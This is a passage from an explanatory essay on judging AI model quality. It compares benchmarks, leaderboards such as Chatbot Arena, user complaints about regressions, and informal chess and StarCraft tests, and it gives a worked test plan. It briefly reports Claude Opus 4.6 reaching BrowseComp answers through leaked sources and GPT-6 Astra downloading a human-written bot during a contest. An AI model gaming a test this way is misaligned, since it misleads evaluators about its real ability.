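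Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models gave the correct answer, which was to drive. Over ten more tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on the first try, with a strange argument about the pollution caused by growing food for walkers, but was wrong on all ten later tries.

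Wunderlich also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven models did better. Many people may have answered without thinking, so the figure is a poor measure of whether people understand car washes. But it does show that a wrong answer to a trick question doesn't necessarily indicate a general lack of common sense.

The question is also a poor guide to which models are stronger overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, answered correctly ten times out of ten, while GPT-5 did so seven times and Gemini 2.5 Pro four. The surrounding instructions can matter just as much. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 trials when its only instructions were STAR, a set of instructions for structured reasoning, but failed all 20 when STAR was part of a longer prompt from a real product.

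A model may reach the right answer through the wrong reasoning. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might answer "drive" because it accounted for the need to have the car there, or because it generally tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, the paper suggests also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which the sensible answer is to walk.

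One study tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a small edit removed a hidden obstacle and reversed the best choice, such as replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly essentially every time when the obstacle was present, but when it was removed, the model still made the same, now wrong, choice 18% of the time. Human raters made the same mistake 10% of the time. All ten models looked better when scored only on the questions with an obstacle, as in the viral test.

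The original failure was fairly narrow. In a separate set of 142 questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% on those where an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They averaged between 82% and 93% on other kinds of hidden obstacle, such as a shop that doesn't offer the required service. A model that fails the car wash question may therefore do well on questions that a person would consider very similar.

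Later models still fell for related traps. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that hid an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting details. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers had selected questions that made a strong model fail, so this result is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Models that had gone along with the plan often stated the relevant fact correctly when asked about the obstacle without the distracting task.

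There is little evidence on whether developers have trained models for the car wash question, but the answer has certainly leaked. Opper later found that Sonar Pro, which can search the web, chose the car and cited the published test. In another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking, even though the question was already well known.

### Do games measure planning and reasoning in general?

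Supporters of games as tests reasonably argue that a chess player has to follow rules, keep track of a changing position and consider what the opponent might do. The opponent's replies also create situations that the model cannot have memorised. If a model does well in many different games, a shared skill such as planning is a more plausible explanation than a separate trick for each game.

The Gemini 3 models led in both chess and Werewolf, and GPT-6 Astra led in both kinds of StarCraft test, which fits this view. But GPT-5.2 did best in a poker benchmark and was far weaker than Gemini 3 Pro at chess. If models have a general planning ability, their performance can still differ greatly between games.

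Across many models, game results may well correlate with scores in coding or mathematics, but much of that correlation could come from newer models being better at almost everything. If ten models were released over three years, each better than the last at both chess and coding, their scores in the two would be strongly correlated. This would be true even if chess scores could not predict which of two models released in the same month was the better programmer. A tester would have to compare models of similar age and size to learn whether they could.

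A correlation across only a few models can also arise by chance. Four models took both Wunderlich's ten-run car wash test and the 100 paired questions by Li and colleagues. The two tests rank them in the same order, except that GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap the last two places. Two random rankings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six.

A correlation between two abilities also does not show that one produces the other. Extra chess training made Qwen3-8B much stronger at chess, but that does not mean it became better at planning trips. To test transfer directly, researchers could measure a model on several unrelated tasks, train it on one game, and then measure it on those tasks again. The correlation between chess and other skills might also weaken if many developers began training heavily for chess.

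*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes ten mental faculties for comparing AI with people. It argues that a system unable to plan would probably struggle with long tasks, but acknowledges that researchers still need to show how such faculties relate to practical work.

For now, a game result is best treated as a reason to test a related ability. If a model tracks the pieces correctly through a long chess game, it may also track changes in a long document well. A user can check this by giving the model ten documents with known changes, some in an unfamiliar format, and counting the changes it finds.

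## When a post and a benchmark disagree

A model near the top of a benchmark can still fail at the task a user gives it. Benchmarks, like posts, can mislead, and users have sometimes noticed a real fault before the developer found it in its own tests. Many readers will still trust the benchmark over a user's post about a failure, because the benchmark has more questions and fixed rules.

### How a benchmark can mislead

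*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues made it the main subject of their review of 445 benchmarks, in which 29 reviewers divided each benchmark into an ability, a task and a scoring method. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the scoring method is to check whether an answer exactly matches the correct one.

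| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Took all their questions from whatever was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Gave evidence that they measured the intended ability | 53.4% |

Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required a particular output format, so a model could reach the right answer and still lose the point.

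These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it missed many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning in general. So if a model with a high GSM8K score fails a logic puzzle in someone's post, the two results don't conflict.

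*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that compare several benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and they should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). A mathematics test that ranks models in the same order as a history test fails the second check and may be measuring how advanced the models are in general.

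**Contamination.** A benchmark can also be valid at release and become less so over time. Models scored significantly lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. A model that can search the web may also find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Leaks are a reason to rerun a test, but they do not always raise the score much.

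A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without ever training on its questions. If a team tries 50 training methods and keeps the ones that raise its model's GSM8K score, it ends up with methods that suit GSM8K. Bean and colleagues expect this to happen with any widely used benchmark, even if every developer acts in good faith.

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models because they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page shows how quickly this can happen. Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 73% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, 4% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The best scores on the three tests are now 98%, 99% and 96%. ARC-AGI-2 was once too hard to separate Maverick from an OpenAI model from the same month, since both scored 0%, and it is now becoming too easy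 to separate the best models. If two models both score 96% and a user finds one of them much better, the user may well be right.

### Crowd-voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena, is partly an informal test and partly a benchmark. Visitors write any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. They choose the task and judge the result, as in vibe-testing, but they don't know which models are answering, and the site pools votes from a very large number of people.

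The site turns votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It calculates the chance that one player beats another with the same kind of formula as Elo ratings, but finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. The method can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as matchups with other models connect them. It assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C.

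Fresh prompts make it hard for a model to memorise the answers, but visitors vote for the answer they like and may not have checked whether it is correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that developers can fit their models to the topics and formats popular on the site.

#### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Maverick entered Chatbot Arena in second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it.

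Llama 4's score of 1417 on LMArena came from a different model from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement, quoted in a comment on thezvi's blog, credited the score to "an experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it, but adds that many of the differences in score were marginal. LMArena's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

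The users' impressions and the original ranking could both be accurate, because the users were judging the released model and the voters liked the experimental one. The released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks when it came out, which fits the users' impressions better than second place does.

#### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies had tested many private variants of their models on the site and published only the best result. It counted 27 from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the people who replied to the paper were defending their own site.

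A company that picks the highest of many scores may gain because voters really prefer that variant, because the variant was lucky, or both. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. The operators replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers had let the simulated variants differ.

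LMArena estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this estimate. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The highest of 50 such scores will be too high by about 2.2 standard deviations on average, or roughly 14 points. The error shrinks as new votes come in after release.

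Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. I think that is correct, but it also means that noise can put four models between identical copies, and readers should ignore gaps of that size.

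The larger concern is that companies may deliberately select models for what the site's voters like. LMArena sees nothing wrong with companies using the site to find their best model. That is reasonable if "best" means best liked by Arena voters, but another variant may be better at writing code or checking a contract. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

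Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena disputed the claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave a figure of 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open models. The paper's estimates come to 38.6% of the data when they include models whose weights anyone can download.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena said it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could use the option, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

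Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address cherry-picking. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but it does not meet Singh and colleagues' request to reveal how the discarded variants did.

### Faults that users noticed first

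In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Willison (2025) remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but this time they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
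- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious mistakes in code.
- A change made at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely next word. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for other models.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks did not capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the tests were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

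A test could miss the first fault because it affected so few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, about four answers in a 500-question test will be affected. Even if all four are wrong as a result, the score falls by only 0.8 points, which is less than many benchmarks vary between identical runs. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up questions. A few users could get much worse answers for a whole conversation while the average score hardly changed.

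Outsiders can't check all of Anthropic's explanation, but it is strong evidence that the users were right, since the company had little reason to invent three embarrassing faults. Its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand is harder to verify.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints that autumn from users who said that Codex, its coding tool, had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault but several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, which happened in more sessions over time. Some users may therefore have got worse results partly because they were using the tool differently.

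### A founder who saw little progress

In early 2025 the founder of a security startup wrote on LessWrong that recent models had barely improved the company's product, which searches large programs for security holes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been a big step forward in 2024. The next two versions brought smaller gains, and OpenAI's reasoning models made no significant difference, even though benchmark scores kept rising. Founders in other industries had told the author similar stories.

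The founder suspected that companies were partly cheating on benchmarks, but also suggested that most benchmarks are short, self-contained puzzles. A security tool, by contrast, has to navigate a huge program and work out what the program's developers meant to protect. Models also tended to report unlikely problems that made them sound clever, which is a more serious fault in an automatic scanner than in a chat.

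Cheating was the weakest of these explanations. One commenter pointed to a benchmark by the search company Kagi, which says its questions are not online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on it, up from 44% for the previous version. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company worked hard to keep test questions out of its training data, but did try to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks and had probably overfitted to some of them.

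Other commenters questioned the founder's own test. The company had built its software around earlier models, and the reasoning models may have needed different prompts and tools. One person in the same field was still unsure whether the models lacked the ability or the prompts failed to bring it out. Someone in market research said AI could by then automate about half of their firm's work. The founder had good evidence about one product, but much weaker evidence about progress in general.

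The observation also went out of date. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, someone asked whether anything had changed. A reply, apparently from the founder, said that things were completely different and that newer models were finding remarkable vulnerabilities.

### A decline that came from the test

On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", meaning that Anthropic had secretly weakened it. The model's accuracy on a test for made-up facts had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth.

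The researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that BridgeMind's first result, 83.3% accuracy, came from six tasks and its second from 30. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* reports that on the six tasks common to both, Claude's score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. (These scores evidently use a different measure from BridgeMind's accuracy, since the 83.3% came from the same six tasks.) Most of the remaining change came from a single invented fact, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes Calcraft calling the comparison "incredibly bad science".

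People can also see a decline when the test has not changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions *habituation*, in which users get used to a model that once amazed them and begin to notice its flaws. A user can check for this by rerunning old prompts and comparing the new answers with saved ones, preferably without knowing which are which. If habituation is the whole explanation, the new answers should be about as good as the old ones.

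Companies don't confirm every complaint. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes an earlier wave of complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic found no widespread problem and said it had changed neither the model nor the software running it, which makes a general decline less likely. But the faults of August 2025 show that a company's usual tests can miss a problem that affects only some users.

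### What to do when the evidence conflicts

1. **Check that both concern the same model and the same claim.** The name may not be enough. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic's apps passed some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers who used Claude Code had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered. The claims may differ too, since "this model is good at mathematics" is compatible with "this model got my tax return wrong".
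2. **Compare the setups.** Look for differences in the reasoning setting, the prompt, the tools and the length of the task, and ask whether the benchmark could have detected the reported problem at all. A test made of short questions can't reveal a fault that appears after three hours of work.
3. **Look for a third source.** It should use different tasks and come from somebody else. Ten posts that repeat one screenshot are still one source, and so are two articles about the same benchmark.
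4. **Decide which is closer to the use in question.** A benchmark of long coding tasks may be a better guide for a programmer than a stranger's chess game, while a detailed post about tax returns may be more useful to an accountant than either. If neither is close, the reader needs a small test of their own.

Sometimes these steps show that both results are right. If they don't, it is better to leave the disagreement open than to average the two, because a 90% benchmark score and a post reporting total failure are not evidence that the model works half the time.

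### Claude Code in spring 2026

The BridgeBench post was part of a larger dispute, for which the procedure gives a more complicated answer. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, wrote that people could no longer trust Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with complex engineering. Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and dated the decline to February. Claude seemed to be thinking less, stopping too early and editing code before reading enough of it. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

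Both sides were discussing Claude Opus 4.6 but making different claims. Some users said Anthropic had secretly weakened the model. Laurenzo's evidence was about the model inside Claude Code, with that program's instructions and default settings. Claude Code could get worse while the model stayed the same, so evidence that the model had not changed could not refute Laurenzo's complaint.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, named two changes to its defaults. From 9 February, the model set the length of its own thinking, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. Cherny also said that a third change hid the model's thinking from users without reducing it. Stored transcripts no longer contained the thinking, and this may have distorted Laurenzo's estimate that it had become about 67% shorter.

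This is a good objection to the 67%, but not to everything in the analysis. Okoth reports that Claude went from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0. File reads are tool calls, so hiding the thinking should not have affected that count. A change in the type of work might have affected it, if the later sessions needed less reading.

Anthropic's tests also differed from ordinary use. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published later that month, describes a bug introduced on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once if a session sat idle for more than an hour, but it went on deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it was doing things. A benchmark that starts each task afresh and runs it without a break would never trigger this bug. Many Anthropic employees also used a different version of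 the program from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their sessions.

The most informative third source was Anthropic's wider investigation, in which the company removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, an instruction to keep answers short caused a 3% drop. But Anthropic had added that line on 16 April, two weeks after Laurenzo's post, so it could not have caused the original complaints. BridgeBench can't serve as a third source, because its two results came from different sets of tasks.

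Laurenzo's decline also began in February, before the earliest of the three changes that Anthropic blamed, the lower effort setting in March. The February change to how long the model thinks might explain the earlier start, or the missing transcripts might have made the decline look earlier or larger than it was. An independent tester could have helped by running the same long tasks with the old and new versions of Claude Code, but neither side's evidence includes such a test. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated Anthropic's explanation but didn't fully trust it.

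The complaints were the better guide for programmers who kept long sessions open in Claude Code. These programmers had good reason to select high effort by hand and, once the bug was known, to start a new session after a long break. Anthropic's tests were probably closer to what a company would see if it sent requests to the model directly, since none of the three changes affected that service.

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not to blame. The evidence supports both conclusions for March and April, but it does not show how much worse the typical session became or explain the reported decline in February.

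## Running an informal test that others can rely on

An amateur can run the kind of repeated test that was missing from the dispute over Claude Code. The cheap options below need only a chat window and some planning. The better ones also need a short program and some money for the model's API, which lets programs send requests to the model.

| Step | Cheap option | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the stopping rule | Send both to a friend before the first game | Post them publicly, with the calculation that will decide the result |
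| 2. Fix the model and settings | Select the version and reasoning setting by hand, and switch off web search | Request a dated version through the API, and save the whole prompt |
| 3. Choose anchor opponents | One engine at one documented setting | Several settings and a second engine |
| 4. Swap sides | Alternate colours | Play every opening once with each colour |
| 5. Vary the openings | List ten common openings in advance | Draw them at random from a published collection |
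| 6. Set an illegal-move rule | The first illegal move loses | Allow a fixed number of retries, and also report the strict score |
| 7. Start each run afresh | Open a new chat for every game, with saved memories off | Let a program start each game with the same prompt and nothing else |
| 8. Keep every log | Save the chats and the game files | Save every request and reply, with times and errors |
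| 9. Publish all results | Post the full score, including abandoned games | Add the logs, the code and a confidence interval |

### Before the first game

Testers should fix the number of games before they start. *SLS-Bench v1*, which tests models on a four-player bargaining game, calls its first rankings "directionally interesting but not rigorous". The models had faced different opponents in different setups, and only three had played enough to get an overall score. In the planned second version, every model will face the same three opponents and play at least 20 games in each setup. That is a big improvement, but a tester could still add games beyond the minimum until the score looks good. Practice games are useful for finding faults in the program, as long as the tester states in the plan beforehand that they don't count.

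The tester also has to decide what information to give the model. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 62% to 37%, while o4-mini's rose from 73% to 87%. With 30 games per setting, o4-mini's gain could be luck, but a tester who chooses the format after seeing such results can easily pick the one that favours the model they prefer.

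People rarely think about the date as a setting, but many models receive it in hidden instructions before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date for six open models on four benchmarks. In the typical combination of model and benchmark, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 turned 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The average score moved by only 2.3 percentage points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day still flipped 4.3% of the answers. In chess, one different move can change the rest of the game, so a tester who repeats a game tomorrow may get a different one even if every other setting is the same.

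Zahran and colleagues checked eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date given to the model by default. They recommend fixing, logging and reporting it. A fixed date makes a run easier to repeat, but the result may be specific to that date. A tester who compares two models should give both the same dates, and using several is safer than using one. In an ordinary chat window, the user can't control the date but can note when each game took place.

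Every model should play the same anchor opponents. IEEE WCCI's *MicroRTS LLM Competition* (2026), a contest in a simple strategy game, scores each entrant against the same six programs and lists games between entrants separately. An entrant's score therefore doesn't depend on who else takes part.

### Playing and publishing

Swapping sides matters more for language models than for people. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a small chess model, trained by Karvonen, that played well as White and lost every game as Black. In its training games, the strong player had always been White. General-purpose models may also play better on one side. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, Grok 3 Mini scored 78% as White and 62% as Black against random moves, although luck could explain a gap of that size.

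The tester should choose the openings before playing, since anyone who picks them during the match can steer towards the ones the model knows.

The illegal-move rule should also specify what the model is told after a mistake. Telling it "illegal move" gives it much less help than telling it "your bishop is pinned". The same rule can cover other games that don't end normally. LLM Chess, for instance, declares a draw after 100 moves so that two weak players can't shuffle their pieces forever.

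Complete logs let other people ask questions the tester didn't think of. Swerdlow published results, recordings and costs for the 171 matches in Brood War Bench. The figures fit a contest in which each of 19 systems played every other once, so readers can infer that a single game decided each pairing.

A published score should appear with its interval. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on 30 programming tasks as 28.0%, with the range, 13.3% to 42.0%, in the next column. Readers can see that a model scoring 33% might be no better.

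### A worked plan: does the model beat a 1500-rated engine?

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a model, here called M, can beat the chess engine Stockfish when its rating is set to 1500. The better version of the test might follow this plan:

- **Claim.** M scores more than half the points against Stockfish 17.1 at the 1500 setting. A draw counts as half a point.
- **Stopping rule.** The match lasts 100 games, whatever the score. With 61 points or more, M beats the engine. With 39 or fewer, M is weaker. Anything in between leaves the question open.
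- **Model.** One dated version of M plays at its high reasoning setting, without tools. At every turn it receives the complete move list and the current position. The program saves the full prompt, including the date.
- **Engine.** Stockfish gets 120 seconds per game plus one second per move, and does not think during M's turn.
- **Openings.** The tester draws 50 at random from a published collection, and M plays each once as White and once as Black.
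- **Illegal moves.** The program replies only "illegal move". A third illegal attempt in the same turn loses the game.
- **Delays and failures.** M loses if it takes more than ten minutes over a move. If the service breaks down, the program sends the request again. If that doesn't help, it replays the game from the same opening, and the tester reports how often this happened.
- **Publication.** The tester posts the results and logs within a week, whoever wins.

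The threshold is 61 points because that is the lowest whole score whose exact 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. If M's real lead is 100 Elo points, it has a good chance of reaching that score in 100 games. In a 20-game match played in a chat window, M would need 15 points and, with the same lead, would fall short nearly four times out of five. If M makes about 40 moves per game, the full match takes about 4,000 requests, which would cost $200 at five cents each.

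Here is how the results might look. The numbers are invented.

| | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points | Points if any illegal move loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As White, 50 games | 33 | 4 | 13 | 35 | 31 |
| As Black, 50 games | 27 | 6 | 17 | 30 | 26 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 30 | 65 | 57 |
| 95% interval for the score | | | | 55% to 74% | 47% to 67% |

M has passed the threshold, and these results would justify the following sentence:

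> In December 2026, this version of M beat Stockfish 17.1 at the 1500 setting by 65 points to 35 (95% interval for M's score: 55% to 74%). M used its high reasoning setting and was allowed up to two retries after an illegal move.

The last column shows why the sentence mentions the retries. M made at least one illegal attempt in seven of its wins and two of its draws. If those games counted as losses, M would have 57 points, and the question would still be open. The result is 65 points because the tester chose the main rule in advance, but a reader who cares about strict play can use the last column.

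The intervals treat all 100 games as independent, but M may play some openings well with both colours. A more careful analyst would therefore add up M's points for each opening and calculate the interval from the 50 totals.

The match gives only a rough estimate of M's rating. A 65% score corresponds to a lead of 108 points over the engine, which would put M at about 1608, but the match alone gives a range of 34 to 184 points for that lead, and the engine's own rating is uncertain too. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the developers calibrated the engine's rating setting with 120 seconds per game plus one second per move, which is why the plan uses that clock. They tied the setting to CCRL 40/4, a rating list for chess programs, so 1500 here isn't equivalent to a 1500 rating on chess.com.

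VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, explains how the developers first calibrated the setting, using a faster clock. In those games, Stockfish set to 1467 performed like a 1471 player, and set to 1558 it performed like a 1522 player. Each result was uncertain by about 50 points. VandeVondele also called the link to the outside list "a bit weak". Two reference engines were 200 points apart in the calibration games but 300 apart on the list.

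Rating lists for engines are also separate pools. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, gives this as the reason Stockfish 17.1 has almost 3800 points on a fast-chess list and 3600 on a slower one. Other engines may be less reliable than Stockfish at playing to a chosen rating. In Chesskobra's thread *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, the user JoAnn Peeler reports testing two engines whose settings seemed "really off".

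To estimate M's rating, the tester would need more anchors, such as Stockfish at 1350, 1650 and 1800, and a second engine from the same list. If M's results against all of them give a rating of about 1600, that estimate is much more believable.

### StarSkirmish Bench

StarSkirmish, the contest in which language models get an hour to write a StarCraft bot, shows how an organiser can turn a public contest into a benchmark. A public match may show only one bot from each model. For version 0.1, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) collected five bots from each of ten models. It added nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots, and each of the 62 entrants played every other six times. It reported each model's average over its five bots rather than its best bot's score.

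Version 0.2 followed less than three weeks later. Among other changes, it switched off web access, which GPT-6 Astra had used in the public contest to download a human-written bot.

| | Version 0.1, 26 September 2026 | Version 0.2, 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, with five runs each | 9, with five runs each |
| Harness | The same for all models | Each company's own |
| Reasoning setting | High | The highest each model offers |
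| Opponents | All other entrants | A fixed roster of 10 human-written and 3 demonstration bots |
| Games per bot | 366 | 234 |
| Score | Calculated from Elo ratings | Share of games won |
| Top of the ranking | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied | GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol |

The fixed roster is an improvement because McPheeters can score a new model without replaying the other models' games, and the standard stays the same from one generation of models to the next.

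But the table doesn't show why Astra pulled away from Opus. Astra may have gained more from extra reasoning, or OpenAI's harness may suit this task better than Anthropic's. The choice of opponents may also have helped Astra. During their hour, models can practise against the same 13 bots that later determine their score. In version 0.1, they also had to play dozens of bots they had never seen, written by other models. A model that is especially good at preparing for known opponents would benefit from the new rules.

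McPheeters could separate some of these causes. Replaying the old bots against the new roster would remove the changes in opponents and scoring, without any new work by the models. Astra and Opus could then each write five bots in the old harness at the highest reasoning setting, and five in their own company's harness at the high setting. That would take 20 one-hour runs.

Luck also affects the ranking, because each model wrote only five bots. McPheeters reports that the best and worst runs were 18 points apart for Gemini 4 Argon, 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. The 18-point gap suggests a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either side of Gemini's average. McPheeters is therefore right to treat Gemini, Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 as tied, since all three scored between 37 and 39. With only one run per model, a tester could have ranked these three in almost any order.

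Practice against strong bots may partly explain why the models' scores differed. In the logs, the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Fable was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. The pattern covers only nine models, and stronger models may simply be better at choosing practice opponents. To test whether the practice itself helps, McPheeters could require the models in some runs to play a set number of games against the strong bots.

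Astra won 7% of the time against the top human-written bots, so better models have plenty of room to score higher on the benchmark. McPheeters notes that real tournaments for such bots are considerably harder.

In the September version, StarSkirmish scores correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. In the October version, they still correlated with two of these, the programming-olympiad test Vals IOI and the machine learning test WeirdML, but correlated less with Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full were near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and near the bottom of StarSkirmish. The rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely reported combined score, was only 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

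McPheeters suggests that developers may have tuned their models for the best-known benchmarks. That is possible, but the selection of models, the harnesses and the scoring had all changed too. The correlation of 0.26 is also very imprecise because it comes from only nine models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong or even negative.

McPheeters has partnered with a company, Good Start Labs, to offer StarSkirmish as an environment for training AI models. That gives the organiser a reason to present the game as an important test, though no obvious reason to favour one developer. Training on the game could also inflate later scores.

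### The winter-break test

In December 2023 many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November, as CIO Dive reported. One popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested the theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task repeatedly, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Over 477 answers for each month, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A standard test of the difference gave a p-value below 0.00000023. If the date made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than once in four million experiments.

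Some other users had trouble reproducing the result. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the theory unproven, and the computer scientist Matei Zaharia told CIO Dive that such a small difference "could well just be due to chance".

If Lynch's calculation was sound, the difference between those two sets of answers is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger problem is that all 954 answers were to one task, and Lynch compared only two months. Repeating the task hundreds of times gave a precise measure of how the model handled that task in those months, but the model might behave differently on another task.

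Even a real difference between May and December may have nothing to do with holidays. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date altered the wording of most answers in five of their six models, and often the length. January dates changed the output of one Llama model five times as much as a typical date did. These models were smaller than GPT-4 Turbo, but the results show that a date can change a model's output for no sensible reason.

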